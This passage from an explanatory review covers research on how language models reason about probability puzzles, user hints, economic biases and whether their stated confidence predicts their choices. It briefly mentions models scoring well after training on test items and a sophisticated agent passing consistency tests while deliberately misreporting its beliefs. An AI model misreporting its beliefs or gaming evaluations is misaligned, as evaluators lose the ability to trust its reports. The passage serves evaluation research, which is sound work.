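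### Recall, misreading and faulty inference

A model that answers "Switch" to the golden-sheep problem may have recalled the classic solution, misread the rules or the goal, or understood the problem but miscalculated. The final answer is the same in all three cases.

The evidence that models recall answers to these puzzles comes from comparing familiar versions with altered ones. Avena and colleagues rewrote several classic paradoxes as different stories with the same mathematical structure. The models were almost perfect on the originals, apart from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. On the rewritten versions, their scores fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzle behind the new story, so the comparison may understate how much they relied on familiarity.

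In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles, changing the answer but keeping the form of the puzzle. They tested 11 models, of which the commercial ones were released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often giving the solution to the original puzzle. The researchers rewrote a variant if a model found an unintended but logically valid answer, so ambiguous wording is less likely to explain the errors.

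Some collections of altered puzzles exaggerate how often models fail. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles to make the answer trivial. They were instructed to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if the models didn't. This is a good way to find examples of recall, but the failure rate on these puzzles is a poor estimate of the rate on altered puzzles in general.

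A model that recognizes a puzzle does not necessarily solve it by recall. In the 2023 experiments, Llama 2 70b identified the Monty Hall problem by name in all ten runs of the classic version, GPT-4 did so in nine, and Claude 2 never did. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that having seen a task in training does not guarantee a correct answer.

Recalling a familiar puzzle can also make a model misread a new one. In the four-door example above, the question left out the host's rule, and the model filled it in from the familiar game. That assumption was harmless because nothing in the question contradicted it. If a puzzle stated a different rule, the same habit would lead the model to replace that rule with the familiar one.

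Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classified the individual steps in the models' reasoning to tell these errors apart. A step can distort a clue in the puzzle, add an unsupported assumption, draw a false conclusion from a correct premise, or reach a correct conclusion from a flawed one. In five small open models, about half of the steps were sound, roughly a quarter to a third drew false conclusions, and fewer than 6% reached correct conclusions from flawed premises. GPT-4o did most of the classifying and agreed with human reviewers 71% of the time, so small differences between the categories are not reliable.

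In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) found a way to test for simple misreading. In their main problem, Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the numbers and ran each version at least 30 times.

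GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Its average score across the versions and several prompts was 0.48, which describes neither result. The researchers then asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models that nearly always failed the original problem did well on these, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, follow the family relations and add. The remaining explanation is that they did not consistently work out how the parts of the original problem were related.

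The same study shows how training on a test can hide this weakness. Llama 3.1 8B at first got almost none of the Alice problems right. After training on examples of them, it scored close to 1 on most versions, including one where Bob replaces Alice, but it still failed on a closely related problem that mentions both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem became public, had the same pattern of scores. This is consistent with the problem having been in its training data but does not prove it.

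Models trained to reason at length did better, but many were still unreliable on a version about friends. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.973 on MATH-500, a benchmark of advanced school mathematics, but 0.588 on the friends problem. A smaller model trained on its outputs scored 0.943 on MATH-500 and 0.003 on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 0.7 across this and two harder versions, and their scores varied only slightly. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are better evidence about how to test for faulty inferences than about how often current models make them.

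These experiments suggest how to investigate a "Switch" answer in the golden-sheep game. An evaluator could first ask which prize the contestant wants and which doors the host can open. If the model gets these right, the evaluator could ask how likely the host is to show the ordinary sheep, given each thing that could be behind the first door. A wrong answer there would be an inference error. If the model answers all of these correctly and still recommends switching, recall becomes a more plausible explanation, although the extra questions may help the model solve the problem.

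### Misleading suggestions

A wrong hint from the user can also change a model's answer. Avena and colleagues added a short passage to each problem that began "My take" and gave an incorrect answer. They tried three versions, and measured the change relative to each model's score without a hint:

- A wrong answer alone, chosen to match a typical human bias, lowered scores by 11% on average.
- The same answer with a flawed argument written by the researchers lowered them by 7%.
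- A wrong answer and argument taken from another model lowered them by 34%.

These are relative changes. A model that scored 0.59 without a hint would score about 0.39 after a fall of 34%.

Every configuration did worse with hints, and chain of thought did not clearly prevent the drop. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the better performers without hints but were highly vulnerable to arguments taken from other models. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant.

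The researchers think models find other models' arguments persuasive because those arguments resemble correct ones in form and plausibility. But the third version differed from the others in its answer as well as its argument. The wrong answer came from the best-performing model that had failed the problem, so capable models may already be prone to that mistake. Giving models that answer without its argument would show how much each contributed to the fall.

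The direction of the change also matters when identifying a biased decision. A model that answers "stay" only when the user favors staying may answer "switch" when the user favors switching. Its errors would then depend on the user's opinion rather than on a preference for either door.

### Belief questions and preference questions

Whether a model gets the probabilities right does not determine how it weighs risks and losses. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave 12 models ten questions about beliefs, such as base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy, and six about preferences, such as attitudes to losses. Each model answered each question 100 times. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human error) or other.

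The table shows the results for the largest model of each family. The study's current draft is from January 2026, but the models are from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs than older and smaller ones, but more human-like answers about preferences. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that larger models are better at finding statistical truths in their training data and that training on human feedback makes their preferences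 more like people's.

A human-like preference does not always lower the expected payoff. In the first part of one of the questions, which comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second part, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the sure option leaves $1,500, and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability, which also averages $1,500.

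Most people take the sure option in the first part and the gamble in the second. This is inconsistent, since only the description has changed. But every option is worth $1,500 on average, so the inconsistency doesn't reduce the expected payoff. Bini and colleagues count a model's answers to this question as rational if it takes the sure option both times. A model that gambles both times is just as consistent, but they classify its answers as "other".

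They also ran two tasks closer to finance. When forecasting a series of random numbers one step ahead, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged fairly accurately how strongly each value depended on the last, while smaller models overestimated this dependence. When deciding how much to invest after seeing a stock's price chart, the larger models were influenced more than the smaller ones by visually striking parts of the chart, as people are. A good result on probability questions would therefore have been a poor guide to how these models invested. The two tasks did not involve the same events, so they don't show whether a model's choices follow its own stated probabilities.

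### Copying biases from research papers

Models may also pick up a bias from texts that describe it as a mistake. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this for *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024.

The models could accept or reject each of a series of coin tosses that paid $6 for a win and cost $2 to $10 for a loss. The researchers used these choices to calculate a loss-aversion score, where 1 means equal weight for losses and gains. In some runs, the models first received the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people (an average of 1.96). In others, they received the abstract of a review that found almost no loss aversion (an average of 1.07). In the control runs, they received no paper.

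GPT-4o's figure was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after the first abstract, and 1.04 after the second. With the full text of the first paper, it was 1.52. Qwen's figure was 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

An agent that accepts losses of up to $5 has a figure of 1.1, and one that accepts losses of only up to $3 has a figure of 1.75. The second agent gives up an average of $1 by turning down the toss that risks $4, and an average of 50 cents by turning down the toss that risks $5. Both agents know that the coin is fair, so the second agent is making a decision error without a belief error.

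The instructions weaken the conclusion that the models copied the bias on their own. Models that were given a paper were also told to answer using only the information provided, while the control group was not. A model might reasonably have taken this as a request to answer as the people in the paper would. Another experiment, which did not have this problem, described how people had supposedly chosen in an earlier study, then asked the models for their own choices. Both models were more loss averse after reading about loss-averse people than after reading about people who sought gains. Whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

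Models copied people's preferences less often when doing so lowered the expected payoff. In another experiment, they read that people prefer one of two currencies, although both have exactly the same value. They then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid 10 units in one currency or the other. When the sure amount was also 10 units, copying did not change the expected payoff, and 37.5% of the runs took the sure amount only when it was in the popular currency. When the sure amount was 5 units, copying halved the expected payoff, and the share fell to 17.0%. A test that used only the 10-unit choice would have found the preference more than twice as often as one that used only the 5-unit choice, but in a case where it was harmless.

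## Whether a model's stated probabilities predict its choices

If a language model gives the other closed door a probability of 1/2, it should refuse to pay a fee to switch. This prediction assumes that the model bases its choice on its *elicited probability*, the probability a person or model reports when asked. But the model may make its choice in a separate conversation without using that number. A *belief-action gap* is a mismatch between an agent's choice and the best choice given its measured belief.

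If a model's choices are largely consistent with its stated probabilities, an evaluator can use its wrong probabilities to predict its wrong choices. Otherwise, the evaluator has to observe the choices directly. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how consistent the two are.

### Two tests that work for any payoffs

An evaluator who sees a mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its choice may not know which payoffs the model is acting on. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a patient has heart disease and then diagnoses the disease. It may have ignored its own estimate, or it may be treating a missed case as far worse than a false alarm.

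Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed two tests that avoid this problem. For each of many cases, the evaluator asks the model for a probability, asks for an action in a separate conversation, and looks up the truth.

The *sufficiency test* checks whether the stated probability includes everything about the truth that the model uses when it acts. In outline, it has three steps:

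1. Group the cases in which the model stated the same probability.
2. Divide each group by the action the model took.
3. Compare how often the event was true after each action. If the rates differ, the actions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

Suppose a model states a 7/12 probability that the prize is behind the other door, whether the host is the standard one or the random one. When switching costs 0.1*V, the model switches with the standard host and stays with the random one. The other door wins in 2/3 of the games where the model switches and 1/2 of the games where it stays. Since the stated probability is the same in both cases, the model must have used information about the host when it chose but not when it stated the probability. An evaluator who relied on the 7/12 would wrongly expect the model to switch every time.

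The evaluator doesn't need to know the payoffs because they affect only how an agent acts on its belief. Once the belief is fixed, the agent has no further information about the truth. If it sometimes switches and sometimes stays at the same belief, the variation must be random and unrelated to where the car is:

P(action | belief, truth) = P(action | belief)

This also holds for agents that dislike risk or give losses extra weight. But the evaluator does need to know the outcomes, because the test compares how often the event was true after each action. The cases must also differ. If every case is the same puzzle, the model's choice cannot be related to where the car is, so the model would pass even if its stated probability had no effect on its choices.

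The argument assumes that payoffs depend only on the action and the truth. A doctor might underestimate how common a disease is in young patients, and treat them more readily because they tolerate the drug better. That doctor would fail the test despite stating a sincere belief. Yamin and colleagues accept this limitation. If payoffs could depend on every detail of a case, some choice of payoffs would explain any set of actions, so no test would be possible.

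The *monotonicity test* checks whether a model chooses an option more often as its stated probability for that option rises. Suppose a model switches in 20% of games when it gives the other door a 50% chance, in 50% of games at a 60% chance, and in 90% at a 70% chance. The test statistic is the smallest change in the switching rate from one probability to the next, which here is 0.3. If the model instead switched in only 40% of games at a 70% chance, the rate would fall by 10 percentage points and the statistic would be −0.1. No fixed payoffs could explain that drop if the model were acting on those probabilities.

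With three or more actions, the evaluator may not know how to rank them. For example, a doctor may be able to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. For each action *a*, let *d*ₐ be its payoff when the disease is present minus its payoff when the disease is absent, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model takes that action when it states a probability of *p*. Then the sum

Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ

must not fall as *p* rises. A computer searches for the values of *d*ₐ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that make the smallest increase as large as possible. The model fails only if the sum falls somewhere for every possible set of values. This test needs neither the payoffs nor the outcomes.

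Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests only if its behavior on those cases could come from an agent that believes the stated probabilities and approximately maximizes its expected payoff. Passing does not prove that the model believes those probabilities, since a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Results on four medical tasks

Two of the tasks used real data and asked whether a patient had structural heart disease or diabetes (including prediabetes). The other two used statistical models built by an expert in pediatric medicine and asked about fever and colic. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

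In all 16 combinations of model and task, the actions contained information about the truth that the stated probabilities lacked. Yamin and colleagues measured this extra information by predicting the truth from the stated probability alone, then adding the action and calculating how far the squared error fell. A smaller reduction means the stated probability left out less of that information. For the monotonicity statistic, higher is better.

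| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Average monotonicity statistic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

Results varied as much by task as by model. The average reduction was 16.3% for heart disease but only 2.1% for fever. On the monotonicity test, results were clearly positive for nine of the 16 model-task combinations, compatible with zero for six, and slightly negative for one (Llama on fever).

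Llama's results show why both tests are useful. Its choices usually moved in the same direction as its stated probabilities, but those probabilities left out much of the information behind its choices. Recalibrating the probabilities did not recover that information, because changing every "30%" to "20%" doesn't separate cases that received the same number.

A model can also fail the sufficiency test because its reports are noisy. If it has a steady belief of 40% but sometimes says 30% and sometimes 50%, its action will contain information about the belief that a single report lacks. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the reports had an average standard deviation of about ten percentage points. The test therefore shows how well the reported number represents what the model acts on, not whether the model acts on a stable belief.

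### One inferred belief behind 16 responses

Smolin and Wilder allow for this noise by treating every response as an imperfect sign of an underlying belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
- judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

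For each case, they asked for 16 responses in separate prompts. Three were judgments of probability, given as a number, a range, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One of these had no stated payoffs, and the other 12 used four thresholds, each described in three ways. For a threshold of one third in the kidney task, the descriptions work as follows, where *p* is the probability of disease:

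- **As a threshold:** the model should screen the patient if *p* is at least 1/3.
- **As costs:** a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, not screening has an expected cost of 2*p*, and screening has one of 1 − *p*. Screening is cheaper when *p* is above 1/3.
- **As a bet at 2:1:** accepting gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. The expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3.

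A model that gives the patient a 25% chance of disease should therefore answer no all three times, and one that gives a 40% chance should answer yes. A model that gives a 60% chance and declines the bet turns down an expected gain of 0.8 points. More generally, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1) if a missed case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm or the bet pays *r* to one. The study also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. The bet is equivalent to the other two only for an agent that cares about average points, since a cautious agent might decline a slightly favorable bet.

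Smolin and Wilder then estimated one belief for each case, a number between 0 and 1. They used a training set to learn how each kind of response tends to change as the belief rises. For a new case, they inferred the belief from some of the responses, such as the three probability judgments, and used it to predict the withheld responses, such as the 13 decisions.

The main measure was *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, while weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second number to the inferred belief did not improve the predictions.

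For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the other responses combined. If such a model gives one patient a higher probability of disease than another, it will usually be more willing to screen the first patient.

A model can have high concordance and still make wrong choices. Suppose a model is told to screen patients at a probability of 1/3 but always waits until its belief reaches 1/2. Its belief predicts its choices perfectly, yet by its own estimate it chooses wrongly for every patient between 1/3 and 1/2. Smolin and Wilder therefore also estimated the threshold each model actually used. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, was closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent descriptions and often required a higher belief before accepting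 a bet.

A model's belief can also change from one run to the next. In another experiment with two models, the researchers generated five passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the passages. A probability stated in one conversation may therefore differ from the belief behind a choice in another, even if the model acts consistently within each.

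### Bets, searches and abstentions

Other researchers have found large gaps between models' stated probabilities and their choices. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. They asked the models about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and offered a bet.

An agent should bet on "yes" if its stated probability is above the market's and on "no" if it is below. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated probability favored, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. About 90% of the bets stayed on the same side when the instructions changed from maximizing expected money to maximizing the expected logarithm of money, so the bets were not random.

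The models may have used a simpler rule and bet on whichever outcome they gave the higher probability. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet on "no", but this rule would have it bet on "yes". Pal and colleagues first checked whether the models could bet sensibly on a coin toss, and all but one did. But a fair coin has no likelier side, so this check could not reveal the mistake.

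Seeing the market's probability might also have changed what the models believed, but that alone would not reverse the bet. A model that moved from 70% to 78% would still be below the market's 80% and should still bet on "no". If it adopted the market's figure, both sides would be equally good.

In another experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that gave reliable answers, but were told to search only when unsure. Pal and colleagues measured whether models searched more often when their confidence was lower, without assuming a particular threshold for searching. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relation, most models scored moderately above 0. Mistral Small scored close to 0 when it stated its confidence in words.

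Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models decline to answer when mistakes are expensive. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence *c* expects to gain *c* − (1 − *c*)λ by answering, so it should answer only if *c* is at least

λ/(1 + λ)

This threshold is 1/2 when the penalty is one point, about 91% when it is ten, and 99% when it is 100. If a model is 67% confident and the penalty is ten points, its expected loss from answering is 2.63 points.

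As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of ten points or more. The researchers scaled the scores by the size of the penalty, and always abstaining would score 0.

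| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that matched it | Score with the model's own choices | Score if the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 61.9% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |

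For the last column, the researchers applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide. Every score improved, so the models lost points by not using the confidence they stated. But the scores were still below zero because the models were also too confident. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices matched its stated confidence most often of the five models, but it still had the worst score. A model that always answers can look more consistent because it is more overconfident.

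### Confident captures in a chess game

An agent can choose the best action given its stated beliefs and still be wrong almost every time. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models play a chess variant in which each player secretly makes one piece royal and can later transfer that status to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

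In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be the royal one, but only one of them was. This is a belief error rather than a belief-action gap, because a player who is confident that a piece is the royal one should capture it. Four other configurations were right more often, from two of 14 captures for GPT-5 mini to four of eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

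It was probably right to be very uncertain here. Joshi built a tracker that had full access to the state of the game and tested it against the same opponent. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, even this tracker did not reliably beat giving every piece an equal chance.

Joshi separately measured the connection between beliefs and moves. In 73.6% of the 91 captures where Flash-Lite had named at least two possible royal pieces, it captured a piece it had not named. It captured named pieces about as often as chance would predict. But capturing a piece is often a good chess move even if the piece is not royal. In one game, the model gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the royal piece, captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the royal one. To call such a move inconsistent, an evaluator would need to know how much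 an ordinary capture was worth compared with the chance of winning at once.

### Why the studies disagree

Model strength explains some of the difference. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models acted more predictably, and Llama 4 Scout left out the most information in the medical tasks. Neither Pal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a model as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra, so their results may overstate the gap in current models. But strength doesn't explain all of the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than much smaller models in some of Pal and colleagues' experiments. Across their seven models, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with calibration.

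*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2026) reports that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although newer and larger Claude models did improve.

How well a model's choices match its stated probabilities can also depend on the task. GPT-4o bet against its stated probabilities most of the time, but it was among the most consistent models when a user told it that its answer was wrong, tending to keep answers it was confident in and change the others.

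Abstention also depends on how the researcher asks. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then showed them the answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Depending on the model, they abstained on 9% to 72% of the questions in one test and 6% to 83% in another. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models decided whether to abstain in their first response to the question, and they almost never did. Models may be more likely to withhold an answer they have already produced than to decline to produce one, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

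There is less evidence about how best to measure confidence. Pal and colleagues used up to three methods: asking the model for a number, reading the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and sampling several answers to see how often they agree. Sampling had the highest average consistency, at 0.61, compared with 0.47 for next-word probabilities and 0.36 for stated numbers. But they used sampling only in the experiment where a user challenged the answer, and stated numbers only in the other two experiments, so the difference may come from the tasks.

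The studies also define agreement differently, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict:

| Study | Choice | What counts as agreement | Does the model have to use the right threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnose, rule out or defer | The action adds no information, and choices move with the stated probability | No |
| Smolin and Wilder, main result | Screen, vote, bet and similar | One belief puts the responses in the right order | No |
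| Pal and colleagues, search | Search or answer | Searches become more common as confidence falls | No |
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Bet on "yes" or "no" | The bet is on the side that the stated probability favors | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Answer or abstain | The choice is on the right side of the threshold | Yes |

The largest gaps appear in the two experiments where the model has to use the right threshold. A model can meet the weaker standard and fail the stronger one if its choices depend on its beliefs but it doesn't adjust its threshold when the payoffs change. In some models, confidence also had little relation to searching, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. But an evaluator who knows how a model ranks cases cannot assume that it will respond correctly to a new fee.

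### Fictional payoffs

The models in these experiments did not gain or lose money. Economists who pay people for accurate probabilities assume that people want more money. An evaluator can't easily assume that a model wants more points, because the points exist only in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues give this as a reason for designing tests that work for any payoffs.

Fictional payoffs can still influence a model's choices by acting as instructions. In the coin-toss check, the market odds implied a 25% chance of heads. To maximize expected money, a model with $100 should bet all of it on heads. To maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which penalizes large losses more heavily, it should bet only about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the correct amount for each stated goal, even though they had no use for the money.

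It is unclear why the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment ignored the penalties. They may have failed to work out the threshold, or their training may have given them a strong habit of answering. Wang and colleagues also told the models explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this made almost no difference. A person who kept answering might not care about points, but for a model, an evaluator can only say that the stated payoffs did not change its choices.

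Telling a model that its probabilities will be scored doesn't establish whether it reports its best estimates. When Yamin and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored by squared error, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed by about as much as they did between ordinary repetitions. These models may already have been reporting their best estimates, or they may have ignored the scoring rule. Llama's probabilities changed by about 22 percentage points, compared with about ten between repetitions, although the rule gives an honest forecaster no reason to change its answers.

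Scoring by the absolute difference would be a better test. That rule favors extreme reports, so a model that kept reporting 70% would clearly not be following the incentive.

### Whether the reported number is a belief

Kumaran's results suggest that a model's stated confidence may be a better predictor of whether the model gives an answer than of whether that answer is correct. He calculated how well each measure of confidence separated the answers a model later gave to the user from those it withheld, and correct answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, numerical confidence typically scored 0.20 higher for the model's decision than for correctness. For next-word probabilities, the typical difference was only about 0.02.

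Stated confidence could have part of this advantage even if it were purely an estimate of correctness, because a model that decides by its stated confidence will make decisions that closely match it. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that next-word probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but barely predicted whether its answer was right. He interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to stand by its answer, and measurements inside two models gave similar results.

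The stated probability can still help an evaluator predict the model's choices. A model that reports 90% confidence in an answer and later gives that answer to the user is consistent, even if such answers are right only half the time. But a user who reads the 90% as the chance of being correct will rely on the answer too much.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for the mismatches they found. The methods of measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They think both probably contribute. Smolin and Wilder take the more practical view that attributing a belief to a model is useful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do. On that view, it is useful to describe their strongest models as having beliefs, at least in one-step decisions about events with two possible outcomes.

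Even when a stated probability is a good measure of a model's belief, an answer of 1/2 does not predict whether the model will switch in the three-door game when switching is free, because that belief makes staying and switching equally good. An evaluator could learn much more by charging the model a small fee to switch, and then offering it a small bonus to switch, than by asking for the probability again.

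## Separating the cost of a wrong belief from the cost of a wrong action

With a switching fee of 0.1*V*, a model that keeps its first door in the standard game loses 0.233*V* on average compared with switching. The loss is the same whether the model thinks the two remaining doors are equally likely to have the prize or correctly gives the other door a 2/3 chance and stays anyway. Teaching the model the correct probability could help only in the first case, because in the second the model already has it and would need to start using it to choose a door.

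### Dividing the regret

Let *U*(*x*) be the expected payoff of option *x* under the correct posterior. The division compares three options, which may coincide:

- *a*\* is the best option under the correct posterior.
- *b* is the option that the agent's own belief recommends.
- *a* is the option that the agent takes.

The regret is *U*(*a*\*) − *U*(*a*). Adding and subtracting *U*(*b*) gives

regret = [*U*(*a*\*) − *U*(*b*)] + [*U*(*b*) − *U*(*a*)]

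The first bracket is the *belief cost*, which is what the agent would lose by acting on its belief. The second is the *action cost*, the further loss from doing something else. The belief cost is never negative, because no option is better than *a*\*, but the action cost can be, because an agent that goes against a wrong belief may end up with a better option.

In the standard game with a switching fee of 0.1*V, the probability of winning by switching must exceed 0.55 for switching to be the better choice, so a player who believes that probability is 1/2 should stay, and one who believes it is 2/3 should switch.

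| Belief | Choice | Belief cost | Action cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | Stay | 0 | 0.233*V* | 0.233*V* |
| 1/2 | Stay | 0.233*V* | 0 | 0.233*V* |
| 1/2 | Switch | 0.233*V* | −0.233*V* | 0 |

In the last row, two errors cancel, so someone who saw only the choice would find nothing wrong with it. But if developers trained this model to act on its probabilities without first correcting them, it would start to stay and would lose 0.233*V* per game.

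Averages can hide this kind of cancellation. Suppose a model believes 1/2 in half of its games and 2/3 in the other half, and always chooses the opposite of the action its belief supports. Its action cost is −0.233*V* in half of the games and 0.233*V* in the rest, so the average is zero, the same as for a model that always follows its beliefs. An evaluator should also count how often the model's choice goes against its belief.

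When switching is free, a contestant who believes each door has a 1/2 chance of winning has no reason to prefer either one. If this contestant stays, the regret of *V*/3 could therefore count as either a belief cost or an action cost. With a one-dollar fee for switching, staying is the best choice given the belief, so nearly all of the *V*/3 is a belief cost. If there is a one-dollar bonus for switching instead, staying goes against the belief, and all of it is an action cost.

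The action cost also differs from what the agent loses by its own estimate. A contestant who believes each remaining door has a 1/2 chance of winning expects 0.5*V* from staying and 0.4*V* from paying to switch. The contestant therefore expects to lose 0.1*V* by switching, although switching really gains 0.233*V*. This estimated loss measures how inconsistent the choice is with the agent's belief, not whether the choice was harmful.

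### A grid world with a locked door

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues used the agent's own estimate. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine text grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, they showed the model the whole grid and whether it had the key. Across 3,194 decisions in 200 runs, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it gave when forced to answer immediately.

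They estimated the model's beliefs with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a fact, such as the agent's position, from the model's internal activations. They used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap was the estimated value lost by the model's move compared with the best single move under the decoded belief. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after.

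Okcu and colleagues also divide a total into two parts, but their second part is the *expected value of perfect information*, which is how much the agent would gain, by its own estimate, from learning the true state before it moved. This rose from 0.214 to 0.314. It is a cost of being uncertain and does not measure the cost of being wrong, as two contestants in the three-door game with a fee of 0.1*V* illustrate:

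- One correctly believes that switching wins with probability 2/3. Knowing where the car is would be worth 0.933*V* on average, compared with 0.567*V* from switching without knowing. The value of perfect information is 0.367*V*, although the belief contains no error.
- The other is certain that the first door hides the car. This contestant sees nothing to gain from more information, so the value is zero, although the false belief costs 0.233*V*.

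The decoded beliefs in the grid world became less accurate after reasoning. In states left out of the probes' training data, the decoded position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. But the division does not measure the loss caused by that inaccuracy.

The inferred values are also a weak basis for measuring losses. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so 0.467 and 0.268 are not measured in a shared unit such as points. The gap shrank at every scale setting they tried, which is better evidence that it shrank than of how much. Since the shortest route in this game is known, counting the extra steps each move adds would give a more meaningful scale.

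The same experiment provides clearer examples of an action cost. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. The experiment also tracked the model's preferred move while it reasoned, and asked it six questions about the neighboring walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were right both before and after the change. However, the questions did not cover everything a good move depends on, so the model could still have been wrong about which way led to the goal.

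### Games against an opponent with a fixed strategy

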